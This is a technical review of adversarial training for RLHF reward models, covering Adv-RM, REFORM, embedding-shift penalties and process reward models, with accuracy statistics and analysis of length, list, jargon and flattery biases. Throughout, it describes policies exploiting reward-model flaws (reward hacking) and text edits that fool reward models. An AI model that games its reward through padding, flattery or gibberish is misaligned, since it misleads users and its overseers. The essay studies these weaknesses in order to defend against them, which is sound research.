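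Adv-RM and REFORM both retrain from scratch on the combined data, which removes the sevenfold difference at the start of training. The new model's final layer is random, so p is near 0.5 for both ordinary and adversarial pairs. The adversarial pairs gain extra weight only if the ordinary data cause the new model to repeat the old model's mistake. Pathmanathan and Huang also tried fine-tuning the existing reward model on the new pairs.

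### Penalties on edited text and shifted embeddings

Tamber and colleagues add a separate penalty to the loss instead of new preference pairs. For a response y and an edited version ỹ, the penalty is

w · max(0, r(x, ỹ) − r(x, y))²,

where w sets its strength. This is a squared hinge. If the original scores 1.2 and the edited version 1.5, the penalty is 0.09w. At 1.3 it is 0.01w, and at 1.2 or below it is zero. The Bradley–Terry loss, in contrast, keeps rewarding a wider gap however wide it already is. Under the hinge, a reward model may score a response with a duplicated word exactly as high as the clean one, which seems reasonable for such a small flaw.

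During training, Tamber and colleagues make one edited version of every response in the batch, whether people chose or rejected it. They use character and word edits, gradient-guided token swaps and inserted sentences. Each edit is applied in a single step, while the attacks in their tests can run for 512 steps. They do not train on swaps proposed by a masked language model. They note that many of these swaps may be valid in context, so a higher score for the edited text would not always be an error.

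Their other approach, projected gradient descent (PGD), is the closest to adversarial training on images. It changes no words. It shifts the vectors that represent the tokens, in the direction that makes the reward model's prediction worse, and trains on the shifted input with the original human label. If e stands for the token vectors of the prompt and responses, the training loss is

L(e) + L(e + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

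To find the shift δ, the method starts from a random point within distance ε and takes one gradient step to increase L, moving the point back if it leaves the allowed region. This δ only approximates the worst case.

To first order, the worst shift of length ε raises the loss on a preference pair by ε · (1 − p) · ‖∇ₑ(r_c − r_a)‖, which is ε times the length of the loss gradient. If ε is 0.1, p is 0.69 and the score gap has a gradient of length 2, the loss rises by about 0.06 from its unshifted value of 0.37. Training can reduce this increase by making the reward model order the pair more confidently or by making its scores less sensitive to small shifts. This assumes that a small shift never changes which response is better. The assumption becomes doubtful if ε is large enough to turn one word's vector into another's, since two answers may differ only in a date or a number.

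Tamber and colleagues tuned w and ε on held-out preference pairs and used the values with the lowest loss as the medium setting. Their combined method applies PGD to every token and one randomly chosen kind of edit to each response. They double w in this version because the PGD loss already includes the ordinary loss, so the ordinary loss is counted twice. Training on paraphrases barely improved the models' robustness, so they left it out.

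### About 1,000 pairs and two rounds

Bukharin and colleagues add around 1,000 adversarial pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model. They then train a new opponent against that model, add the responses it finds to the enlarged dataset, and retrain the reward model. They stop after two rounds because their attack no longer succeeds, though a different attack might still succeed.

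In the simulation, policies did best when their reward model was trained with around 1,000 adversarial pairs, and did worse with more. Bukharin and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the opponent's responses are not very diverse. The toy model above shows how this could happen. Further copies of one kind of bad response add little information about the flaw, but they keep lowering the weight on whatever else those responses have in common. Wrong labels would produce the same pattern, and the results don't show which explanation is right. A third round brought minimal gains.

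Bukharin and colleagues put ordinary RLHF at 224 GPU-hours on A100 processors, with 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Adv-RM with two rounds takes 672, three times as many. That total matches three reward models, two opponents and one final policy, so it seems to leave out the time spent training R₂. Most of the extra 448 hours go to training the opponents.

Methods that edit existing text avoid this extra computation because they don't need a second policy. Tamber and colleagues trained their combined 3-billion-parameter reward model in about nine hours on four H100 processors, or about 36 GPU-hours. The figures are only roughly comparable because this model is smaller and the processors are faster.

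### What a wrong label teaches

Human labels contain disagreement, which determines the score gap that minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss. If people prefer the ordinary response in 79% of pairs of some kind, the loss is lowest when the gap is log(0.79/0.21), or about 1.3. Assumed labels mark the adversarial response as rejected in every pair of that kind, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The reward model therefore overestimates how often people prefer the ordinary response, even where most of the labels are right.

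The harm done by the remaining fifth depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. If the wrongly rejected responses have nothing in common that sets them apart from other good answers, the ordinary human-labelled pairs outweigh them and they do little harm. But if R₂ gives terse answers low scores, the search returns many good terse answers along with the gibberish. These are all labelled "rejected", so the reward model learns to score terse answers low.

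A mislabelled false negative does more damage in policy training. REFORM marks some unusual responses as chosen, including the garbled refusal to the shampoo prank. If such a response is poor, adding the pair trains the reward model to overrate it, and policy training makes overrated responses more common.

The hinge penalty does less harm when an edit happens to correct a wrong date. It stops the score from rising but never requires the corrected version to score lower, so the reward model becomes less sensitive to the date without learning to prefer the error.

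### Asking people about the policy's own responses

Developers can avoid assumed labels by having people judge the latest policy's responses. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added these comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models and policies on all the data, and then repeated the process. Their reward models had become unreliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of highly scored responses in the data. A policy trained for high scores produces such responses, but they tend to be less varied, so the researchers collected data from several versions of the policy at once.

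To test whether the new comparisons were better or just more numerous, they trained two policies with 52 billion parameters under identical settings. One used about 44,000 comparisons of responses from the original models. The other used the same number, with a third from the original models, a third from best-of-n sampling and a third from the repeatedly retrained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is strong evidence that fresh labels help, because people judged the outcome and the amount of data was equal. However, the crowdworkers' ratings of the policies still didn't match the reward models' predictions, so the result doesn't show that the reward models became accurate at high scores.

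Held-out agreement should also be interpreted carefully, because it depends on which responses are compared. The final reward model matched 74% of human choices between responses from the original models, 70% between responses selected by best-of-n sampling and 67% between responses from the retrained policies. The researchers attribute the decline to harder comparisons, as the responses improve and the differences between them shrink.

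The same work contains a warning about data that consist mainly of bad examples. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and then picked the more harmful of two responses. The dataset therefore showed what to avoid but gave little guidance on how to answer a harmful request very well. Early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Adv-RM's pairs are similarly one-sided, because their chosen responses are only above average and their rejected ones are terrible. These pairs make up only part of the training data, so the effect is probably weaker, but they can't teach a reward model to tell a good answer from an excellent one.

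The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) says that collecting human preference labels repeatedly is effective but expensive and slow. Some developers still do it every week, as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes. Meta's Llama 2 project began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the training data throughout. Because of the cost, researchers often simulate repeated collection with a gold reward model, as in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025).

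Fewer labels are needed if people label only the most informative pairs. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) added 100 small output networks to a reward model, whose predictions differ where the model is uncertain. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, and the method requests a label for the pair on which the 100 predicted preference probabilities vary most. In one example, a prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The predictions vary least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", a pair whose label would teach the model almost nothing, and most for "positive" and "Neutral."

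Adv-RM uses disagreement between reward models as the label, while Asghari and colleagues use it to decide which label to request. The second use fits the correlations better, because disagreement over ordinary responses shows that a reward model is unsure but does not show which response is better.

The method used fewer than 20,000 labels to produce a policy that matched one trained on 200,000 labels for the starting policy's responses. Part of the gain comes from a change to policy training rather than from fresh labels. All the labels came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, and the same model was used to compare the policies. Whether the tenfold reduction in labels holds with human labellers is an open question.

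### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics, a program can often determine whether a response is wrong. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, use this to train process reward models, which judge each step of a solution instead of the whole response. A generator takes a correct step from a reference solution and alters it, and the process reward model classifies the result as correct or incorrect. Both start from Llama-3.1-8B. A set of automatic checks supplies the true label, and the rewards are as follows:

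| Altered step | Process reward model's verdict | Generator's reward | Process reward model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 0 | +1 |
| Correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

The generator loses a point whenever it leaves the step correct, so it can't gain by submitting correct steps as attacks. Adv-RM has no such safeguard, because only its two reward models check the opponent's responses.

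The checks first confirm that the altered step is close to the original but not a copy. For instance, it must be between half and twice as long as the original. They then compare its algebra and numerical values with those of the reference step and look for inconsistent units, violated theorem conditions, and illegal operations such as division by zero. According to the conference summary of *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, presented at ICML 2026, neither a person nor a large AI judge is involved. The labels still rest on the assumption that a valid step will match the reference, and a valid step that takes a different route may fail the comparison.

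Juneja and colleagues alternate between training the generator and the process reward model, updating one for five steps while the other stays fixed. Half of the reward model's training data are correct reference steps, and the rest are altered steps from the current generator and earlier versions of it. The steps from earlier versions help the reward model retain what it learned from older errors. The generator's errors became subtler over time. For a problem about rolling a die twice, it first miscounted the odd faces. Later it computed two conditional probabilities correctly, 2/6 and 1/6, but took their plain average, 1/4, instead of weighting them by 1/3 and 2/3 to get 2/9. The searches for adversarial chat responses seldom produce errors this fluent.

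The process reward model also agreed better with human labels on part of PRM800K, a collection of solution steps labelled by people, where it had the highest accuracy, precision and recall of the methods compared. Juneja and colleagues report that other language models were more accurate when it guided them through problems, by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest competing process reward model. A simple average of the scores they list for five benchmarks and four language models gives a smaller gain of about 2.3 points.

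The individual cases that Juneja and colleagues describe are mixed. The process reward model accepted a proof that applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms do not strictly alternate, and another that used Jensen's inequality outside the range where it holds. They suspect that the generator rarely produced errors of this kind, even though the automatic checks cover them. They also count it as a success that the model flagged a chemistry step for failing to convert centimetres to metres. But the pressures listed in that step are the ones that a correct conversion gives, so the flag looks more like a false alarm.

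This approach needs a reference solution and a test of correctness. Most prompts to a chat assistant have neither, so for those developers must still choose between paying people to label the responses and assuming what the labels would be.

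## Whether agreement with held-out human judgments rises

Adversarial training has so far left held-out agreement almost unchanged. Tamber and colleagues tested their combined method at two strengths on reward models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Bukharin and colleagues scored a reward model retrained with Adv-RM, and Pathmanathan and Huang scored two that they retrained with REFORM. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues retrained a reward model for clinical counselling on behaviours that a policy had exploited (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, 2026). The table gives accuracy in percent before and after adversarial training. The last column gives the standard error of a single score, calculated from the size of the test set.

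| Reward model | Test set | Source of labels | Before | After | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined method, 3B, medium | PPE | Public votes | 61.3 | 60.7 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Combined method, 3B, high | PPE | Public votes | 61.3 | 61.4 | +0.1 | 0.4 |
| Combined method, 8B, medium | PPE | Public votes | 63.4 | 64.2 | +0.8 | 0.4 |
| Combined method, 8B, high | PPE | Public votes | 63.4 | 63.9 | +0.5 | 0.4 |
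| REFORM, 7B | Helpful–Harmless | Crowdworkers | 63.28 | 62.69 | −0.59 | 2.1 |
| REFORM, 7B | BeaverTails | Crowdworkers | 68.75 | 67.01 | −1.74 | 2.0 |
| Clinical reward model | Its own test set | Psychologists | 78.48 | 78.61 | +0.13 | Unknown |
| Adv-RM, 8B | RewardBench | Mostly not votes | 83.29 | 83.99 | +0.70 | 0.7 |
| Combined method, 3B, medium | RewardBench 2 | Mostly not votes | 65.3 | 65.1 | −0.2 | 1.1 |
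| Combined method, 3B, high | RewardBench 2 | Mostly not votes | 65.3 | 64.4 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Combined method, 8B, medium | RewardBench 2 | Mostly not votes | 70.3 | 71.4 | +1.1 | 1.1 |
| Combined method, 8B, high | RewardBench 2 | Mostly not votes | 70.3 | 70.3 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

Seven of these comparisons use human preferences as labels. Accuracy rose in four and fell in three, and the largest fall was about twice the largest rise.

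### What the test sets contain

The human-preference part of PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, consists of 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where visitors wrote their own prompts and voted between two responses without knowing which models had written them. Tamber and colleagues trained their reward models on other datasets, with different prompts and different people's judgments, so PPE is the best available test of whether agreement with people rises in general. The REFORM test sets are a narrower check because they are samples of 512 pairs from the same two collections as the training data.

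RewardBench (Lambert et al., 2024) has 2,985 pairs of responses in four categories, Chat (358), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431). Its labels mostly follow from how its makers built the pairs. In Reasoning, the chosen response is a correct solution or a working program, and the rejected one contains an error. In Safety, the label depends mainly on whether the assistant ought to refuse. Most of the rejected responses in Chat Hard are fluent but fail to do what the prompt asked. People would probably agree with most of these labels, but a reward model could score higher by spotting more bugs in code, which is little evidence that it has learned more about what people like.

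RewardBench 2 (2025) has 1,865 prompts, most with one chosen and three rejected responses. A reward model gets such a prompt right only if it scores the chosen response above all three others, so guessing earns 25% instead of 50%. The labels come largely from programs that check whether responses follow instructions, from LLM judges and from how the responses were produced, with some manual checking. A score of 65% here therefore measures something quite different from 61% on PPE.

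These differences may explain why one of the larger gains that Tamber and colleagues found on RewardBench 2 didn't extend to the human votes in PPE. Besides the combined method, they trained 3-billion-parameter models with one method at a time, at three strengths each. The strongest training against inserted sentences raised the RewardBench 2 score from 65.3% to 67.3%, but the same model scored 61.2% on PPE, against 61.3% without adversarial training. The model may have become better at noticing irrelevant text, which one RewardBench 2 category tests but Arena voters seldom have to consider.

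### Which changes exceed chance

If a reward model orders a share p of n pairs correctly, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 512 pairs and an accuracy near 70%, this is about 2 percentage points. For PPE it is about 0.4 points, or 0.5 if a third of the votes were ties, which don't count towards accuracy. Only three changes in the table clearly exceed the standard error beside them, and all three are on PPE. Of these, only the 8-billion-parameter model's gain of 0.8 points reaches twice its standard error.

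This comparison is crude because both versions of a reward model score the same pairs. The two versions are both right or both wrong on most pairs, and only the remaining pairs affect the change in accuracy. Suppose that, out of n pairs, only the retrained model is right on b and only the original is right on c. The change in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is roughly √(b + c)/n. None of the studies reports b and c, but the net change still limits how the results can be interpreted.

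On the Helpful–Harmless sample, REFORM's drop of 0.59 points is a net loss of three pairs. Even if the two models differed on those three pairs alone, the change would be only 1.7 standard errors. On BeaverTails, the net loss is about nine pairs, which would exceed two standard errors only if the models differed on no more than 20 of the 512 pairs. They probably differed on more, because a reward model that gets a third of the pairs wrong is likely to give the two responses in many pairs nearly equal scores, and retraining from scratch can easily reverse their order.

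A sample of 512 is also too small to show that REFORM does no harm. If the two models differed on a tenth of the BeaverTails pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a loss of about 4.5 points to a gain of about 1. In the published version of the paper, Pathmanathan and Huang state that REFORM improves robustness without degrading reward quality on data like the training data. The two accuracy results are consistent with that claim but don't rule out a loss that developers would care about.

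The clinical result is too small to interpret. Baldo and colleagues do not state the size of their test set, but it would need about 100,000 pairs to bring the standard error down to 0.13 points, and their reward model's original training set had only about 30,000.

Adv-RM's category scores are more informative than its overall score. Chat Hard rose from 61.18% to 64.04% and Reasoning from 89.38% to 90.70%, while Chat fell from 97.21% to 96.09% and Safety from 85.41% to 85.14%. Given the category sizes, that is a net gain of 13 pairs in Chat Hard and net losses of four in Chat and two in Safety. The overall score is the plain average of the four categories, so the 13 Chat Hard pairs add 0.72 points to it. That is slightly more than the entire rise, because the changes in the other three categories roughly cancel out.

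A net gain of 13 pairs exceeds two standard errors if the two models differed on no more than 42 of the 456 Chat Hard pairs, which is possible. However, Bukharin and colleagues tested their reward models every ten training steps and picked checkpoints by their RewardBench scores. RewardBench was therefore part of the training procedure, and the score of a checkpoint picked this way is too high on average.

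The bias cancels only if both reward models were chosen from the same number of versions. If the versions' scores varied independently with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of five would be about 0.6 points above the average and the best of fifteen about 0.9. A difference of 0.3 points could then come just from trying more versions of one method. Bukharin and colleagues don't say how many versions of each model they compared, so the size of this effect is unknown.

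### How much accuracy varies between training runs

The 8-billion-parameter model's gain of 0.8 points on PPE is the best evidence in the table that agreement can rise. The gain exceeds two standard errors if the original and retrained models disagreed on fewer than about a quarter of the pairs, or fewer than about a sixth if a third of the votes were ties. Tamber and colleagues chose the training strengths on the 3-billion-parameter model and reused them for the larger one, so the gain does not come from picking the settings that happened to score best on the larger model.

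However, this calculation covers only the chance variation from which pairs are in the test set. Two reward models trained in the same way would also differ somewhat in accuracy, and Tamber and colleagues report one run for each setting. Their 15 single-method runs with 3-billion-parameter models give a rough idea of this variation. These models scored between 60.6% and 61.6% on PPE, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. Some of that spread must reflect real differences between methods, but the scores for paraphrase training at increasing strengths were 61.0%, 60.7% and 61.2%, which looks more like noise than an effect of strength.

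If all of that spread is noise, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so a gain of 0.8 is again about two standard deviations. The table contains four comparisons on PPE. If adversarial training had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would show a change this large would be about one in six. This is only approximate because the comparisons share baselines. The gain could well be real, but repeating the experiment once would be more informative than any further analysis of it.

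Tamber and colleagues also measured the Bradley–Terry loss on held-out preference pairs. All 17 of the adversarially trained 3-billion-parameter models had a lower loss (0.171 to 0.182) than the ordinarily trained model (0.184). This is limited evidence of better agreement, because they used the same loss to choose the training strengths, and even the low and high strengths had to give a lower loss than ordinary training. They did not choose strengths this way for the 8-billion-parameter model, whose loss was 0.157 with ordinary training, 0.154 at medium strength and 0.158 at high strength.

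The loss can also fall without the ordering improving. If a reward model scores the wrong response 2 points higher, the loss on that pair is 2.13. Retraining that narrows the gap to 1 point lowers the loss to 1.31, but the pair is still in the wrong order. Penalties on edited text could have this effect by making the model less confident overall. That would explain why the held-out loss fell in every 3-billion-parameter model while accuracy on PPE mostly didn't rise. The held-out pairs also aren't purely human-labelled, because models produced many of the labels in the Skywork collection.

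### Why a large gain was unlikely

Very few pairs in an ordinary test set resemble adversarial pairs. If f is the share that do, and training raises accuracy on those pairs from a₀ to a₁ and changes nothing else, overall accuracy rises by f · (a₁ − a₀). With f at 0.1%, a reward model that goes from getting all of them wrong to getting all of them right gains 0.1 percentage points, which is 16 pairs on PPE.

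Retraining also changes which response the model prefers in unrelated pairs, and this would hide such a gain. If the two models differed on a tenth of all pairs, a test set would need about 400,000 comparisons for a gain of 0.1 percentage points to equal two standard errors. Held-out accuracy is therefore almost useless for detecting whether a reward model has stopped rewarding gibberish. Fixing that flaw could still matter a great deal in policy training, because the policy learns to produce more of the responses that the reward model overrates.

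The real value of f is unknown, but for severe errors it is surely small, since the responses on Chatbot Arena come from finished chat models. Even the policy that Bukharin and colleagues deliberately overoptimised produced a response that met their strict criterion only 1.34% of the time. If 1.34% of test pairs contained such a response and the reward model got all of them wrong, correcting them would raise agreement by 1.3 percentage points.

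A larger gain would require the adversarial pairs to teach the reward model something that applies to ordinary responses. Chat Hard is a natural place to look for this, because its rejected responses were meant to be tempting and Adv-RM gained most there. But the weaknesses that Adv-RM exposed in public reward models, such as giving high scores to unpunctuated text, have little in common with fluent answers that miss the point of the prompt. Either the training made the model's scores depend more on content, or the 13-pair gain came mostly from luck and checkpoint selection.

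Disagreement among people further limits the possible gain. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that the people who labelled its training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and a separate group of labellers on about 77%. The Anthropic researchers who collected the Helpful–Harmless data agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. REFORM's original reward model matched the crowdworkers on 63.28% of the test sample, so it predicted their choices about as well as the researchers did. Baldo and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which even psychiatrists using a shared, calibrated rubric agreed poorly when they rated language-model responses.

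These agreement rates imply a rough ceiling on how often a reward model can match human judgments. Suppose a share q of people prefer the more popular response in a pair. Two people picked at random then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². A perfect reward model, which always picks the more popular response, matches a random person with probability q. If q is the same for every pair, an agreement rate of 73% implies that q is 0.84. If people are instead unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the perfect model matches them 73% of the time. The ceiling for data with 73% agreement therefore lies between 73% and 84%, depending on how the disagreement is distributed across pairs.

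Disagreement also makes real improvements look smaller. When a reward model switches from the less popular response to the more popular one, its expected accuracy on that pair rises from 1 − q to q, a gain of 2q − 1. If q is 0.84, the gain is 0.68, so correcting one pair in a hundred raises measured accuracy by about 0.7 points. On close pairs, where q might be 0.55, correcting the same share adds 0.1 points.

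PPE has only one vote per comparison, so it has no comparable agreement rate to serve as a ceiling. But Athene-RM-70B, a reward model almost nine times as large as the 8-billion-parameter one, matched 66.56% of the votes. A gain of 0.8 points is a quarter of the gap between the two models, so it is not trivial. It would be unreasonable to expect adversarial training to add five or ten points on this test.

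### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Adversarial training might even lower agreement. Tsipras and colleagues found that robust image classifiers were less accurate on unaltered pictures, and the same could happen with text if a feature is easy to exploit but still helps predict human choices. Suppose a reward model can tell the responses apart only by length in a tenth of test pairs, and people picked the longer response in 60% of those. A reward model that favors longer responses gets 60% of these pairs right, while one that has learned to ignore length gets 50%. Ignoring length therefore lowers overall accuracy by one percentage point, even if length never made an answer better.

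Earlier work on language models had mixed results. Tamber and colleagues cite two methods, FreeLB and ALUM, that trained models on shifted embeddings and improved both robustness and task performance. They also cite studies in which similar training made chat models harder to attack but less useful.

Their own results are evidence against a large trade-off between robustness and accuracy. The strongest training on character and word edits cut the success rate of those edits from 93.3% to 29.7%, while the reward model's accuracy on PPE rose from 61.3% to 61.6%. The strongest training on gradient-guided swaps cut their success rate from 95.3% to 42.0%, with an accuracy of 61.1%. If robustness to these attacks greatly reduced accuracy, changes this big should have lowered it by much more than a fraction of a point. Stronger training did not consistently lower accuracy.

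A small drop in agreement is harder to rule out. Of the 15 single-method models with 3 billion parameters, 11 scored below the original on PPE, one matched it and three scored above. Their average was 61.1%, 0.2 points below the original. But all 15 are compared with a single run of the original, so if that run scored slightly high by chance, the same pattern would appear without any real drop.

Two of the methods show the clearest signs of lowering agreement with human judgments. Training on shifted embeddings had the lowest average on PPE (60.8%), although it did about as well as ordinary training on RewardBench 2. Paraphrase training scored below the original at all three strengths on both benchmarks. Wu and colleagues' paraphrase-trained model lost more, 4.2 points on Chat Hard. People care about wording, so a reward model trained to score two phrasings alike may become worse at predicting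 which one they would prefer. This explanation is tentative because all the losses on PPE and RewardBench 2 are within about one point.

The results are more encouraging for rerankers, which reorder the passages that a search engine has found. Tamber and colleagues applied the same methods to rerankers and tested them on 12 collections with relevance judgments. Of 15 single-method rerankers, 11 beat the original on average and two did worse. For reward models, averaged over PPE and RewardBench 2, four did better and nine did worse. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that the trend is less clear for reward models and point to known problems with reward-model benchmarks. Real gains may also be easier to see in rerankers because judging whether a passage answers a query depends less on taste than judging which of two chat responses is better.

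The clinical reward model is a useful test of whether many assumed labels do damage. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000, so a third of the enlarged dataset had labels that no psychologist had given. Accuracy did not change. Many of these pairs may have had little effect because the original reward model already scored the chosen responses highly, so it probably ordered many of the pairs correctly before retraining.

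### The missing comparison

None of the four studies compares adversarial pairs with the same number of ordinary pairs labelled by people, so a rise in accuracy could be due to the extra data alone. Where accuracy didn't change, the same number of ordinary pairs might have raised it.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that doubling the number of human comparisons raised a reward model's validation accuracy by about 1.1 points. Going from 30,000 pairs to 45,000 is 0.58 of a doubling, so at that rate the clinical reward model would have gained roughly 0.6 points from ordinary pairs, compared with the 0.13 it gained from the new ones. REFORM enlarged its datasets by at most a few per cent, and 5% more ordinary data would add less than 0.1 points, far too little to detect with 512 test pairs. The rate comes from summaries of online posts and may differ for counselling or safety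 data, but it suggests that ordinary comparisons are the better choice if developers can afford them and only want to raise held-out agreement.

Bukharin and colleagues trained another reward model that could have served as a control, but they report RewardBench scores only for Adv-RM and ordinary training. They trained it with a method called RRM, which adds pairs in which one response was written for a different prompt. These pairs are neither adversarial nor labelled by people, so the model's score would show whether almost any extra data raises the RewardBench score.

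Tamber and colleagues' penalties add no preference pairs, so the right control is a similar penalty on edits that were not chosen for their effect on the score. Their training on simple character and word edits comes close to this control. Averaged over the three strengths, accuracy on PPE was 61.4% with these edits and 61.2% with swaps guided by the reward model's gradient. Searching for the most damaging edit therefore brought no visible advantage in agreement with people, whatever its effect on robustness.

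A proper experiment would train reward models on the original data alone, on the original data plus adversarial pairs, and on the original data plus the same number of ordinary human-labelled pairs. With five runs for each dataset and a test set the size of PPE, it could detect differences of about 0.6 points. A further set of runs with human labels on the adversarial pairs would also help. If accuracy were higher than with assumed labels, the assumed labels would be limiting adversarial training, and developers would know that it is worth paying annotators to check the pairs.

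## Whether reliance on length, style and wording falls

Two reward models can match human choices equally often even if one scores answers on their content and the other partly on their length. Accuracy barely changes after adversarial training, so it does not show whether the reward model still relies on spurious features, which raise the score without making the response better. So far, there is little evidence that searching for errors in general reduces reliance on length or formatting. Training against a specific feature does reduce the reward model's preference for it, sometimes to below people's own preference.

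### How length comes to raise the score

Suppose people chose the longer response in 60 of 100 pairs, and a reward model can tell only which response is longer. If it gives the longer one w extra points, its average loss is

−0.6 · log σ(w) − 0.4 · log σ(−w).

The loss falls from 0.693 at w = 0 to its minimum of 0.673 at w = log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405, where σ(w) = 0.6. The improvement is small, but training will still move w toward this value because using any feature that predicts the labels lowers the loss.

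Longer responses can win 60% of the time even if nobody likes length. Perhaps they more often include a step that the shorter ones leave out. Length would not help a reward model that always detected the missing step, but it still helps one that detects it in only half the pairs. The model scores the two responses in each of those pairs far apart, so those pairs barely affect its parameters any more. In the other half, the longer response still wins 60% of the time, so the weight on length stays at 0.405.

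Policy training then magnifies the preference. If a long and a short version of an answer are equally good and the policy initially writes them equally often, a reward lead of 0.405 for the long version multiplies its odds by exp(0.405/β), or 1.5^(1/β). The policy then writes the long version 88% of the time with β = 0.2 and 98% of the time with β = 0.1. A reward model can therefore reproduce a mild human preference exactly and still lead to a policy that almost always writes the longer answer.

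Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for patterns like this in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection. When only one response in a pair used a list or similar structure, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%. They describe the labels as human choices, but many came from models, so the patterns may not reflect only human preferences.

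Some patterns are accidents of how the dataset was built. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every chosen response puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every rejected response puts it under an "Answer" heading. Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and found that a reward model's accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%, although the mathematics was the same.

### What people prefer when only one feature changes

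A reward model that scores lists higher is partly correct if people like lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how far reward models' preferences differ from people's by building pairs of answers that differ mainly in one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. A language model first rewrote an answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions, so any traces of the rewriting should appear in both.

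The test used 100 questions per feature and four reward models trained on the Skywork data, and three people judged each pair. Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the human judges on 39.4% of pairs. The strength of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Part of the difference in size is expected because people are inconsistent, while a reward model always picks the higher score, but this does not easily explain the difference in sign.

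The average hides large differences between features:

- **Jargon and vagueness.** The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, and chose the jargon-heavy or vague version much more often than people did.
- **Length.** They chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time and often disagreed with people about which pairs deserved it.
- **List structure.** They chose the list 89.5% of the time, but people did so about as often. Disagreement was only about 13% to 15%.
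- **Sycophancy.** They chose the flattering version somewhat less often than people, who were split about evenly, yet disagreed with them on about 41% of pairs.

The high disagreement on sycophancy does not mean that the reward models overrated flattery. If people choose the flattering answer half the time, a reward model that ignores flattery and picks at random also disagrees with them half the time. The low disagreement on lists is also less impressive than it looks, because two judges who each independently chose the list 89.5% of the time would disagree on only 19% of pairs.

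LLM judges did worse on flattery. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Developers who use judges like these to label adversarial responses could therefore teach the reward model a preference for flattery that it did not have before.

People's quick votes may also differ from their careful judgments, so a reward model that stops favouring length can agree less with the votes and more with the judgments. Suppose voters chose the longer response in 60 of 100 pairs, while judges who checked the content chose it in 45. A model that always picks the longer response would match the voters in 60 pairs and the judges in 45, while one that picks at random would match each group in about 50.

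Style control, as used for the Chatbot Arena rankings, tries to separate the influence of style from that of quality statistically. It adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model of the votes to estimate how much of a language model's success they explain. This estimate depends on the assumption that length and quality can be told apart in ordinary answers, where the more thorough answer is often also the longer one. Rewritten pairs avoid this problem as long as the rewriting changes only the feature being tested. The people who judged these pairs also had to justify their choices in writing, so their judgments were probably more careful than Arena votes.

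### What a search without a named target changes

Adv-RM's opponent avoids responses that both of its reward models overrate, so if both favour length, it does better with shorter responses. If nothing else affected length, the adversarial responses would be short, and labelling them "rejected" would strengthen the reward model's preference for long ones. In practice, the opponent probably relies much more on gibberish and other oddities than on length. But the weaknesses it exposed in public reward models did not include a preference for long or heavily formatted answers, so there is no reason to expect retraining to remove one.

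REFORM includes a more direct test. Pathmanathan and Huang had Llama 3 70B alter the chosen responses in their test pairs by making them wordier or by capitalising, repeating or misspelling harmful words. They left the rejected responses unchanged and measured how much less often the reward model scored the chosen response higher after the changes.

On average, REFORM lost less accuracy than ordinary training or RRM, which adds responses written for other prompts. It did slightly worse on capitalisation. In the published abstract, Pathmanathan and Huang report an average improvement in robustness of 35% to 45%. If this means that the accuracy loss shrank by, say, 40%, a reward model that used to lose 30% of its correct rankings would now lose 18%. REFORM also needed far less data, expanding the Helpful–Harmless training set by 10%, while RRM expanded it eightfold, from 42,537 pairs to 340,296.

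However, the verbosity test does not measure whether the reward model favours length, because it pads only the chosen response. A reward model that gave a point for every extra word would pass perfectly, and one that fails is penalising padding too heavily. Detecting a preference for padding would require padding the rejected response and checking whether it then scores higher than the chosen one.

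The individual scores that Pathmanathan and Huang print show why the direction matters. Each row below is one chosen response, scored before and after the alteration. (They head the second set of scores "Rejected Reward", but these appear to be REFORM's.)

| Alteration | Ordinary reward model | REFORM |
|---|---|---|
| Wordier | 4.63 → −15.44 | 3.81 → 4.53 |
| Harmful words repeated | 3.28 → −8.38 | 3.39 → 8.75 |
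| Harmful words capitalised | 1.71 → −0.34 | 2.09 → 1.47 |

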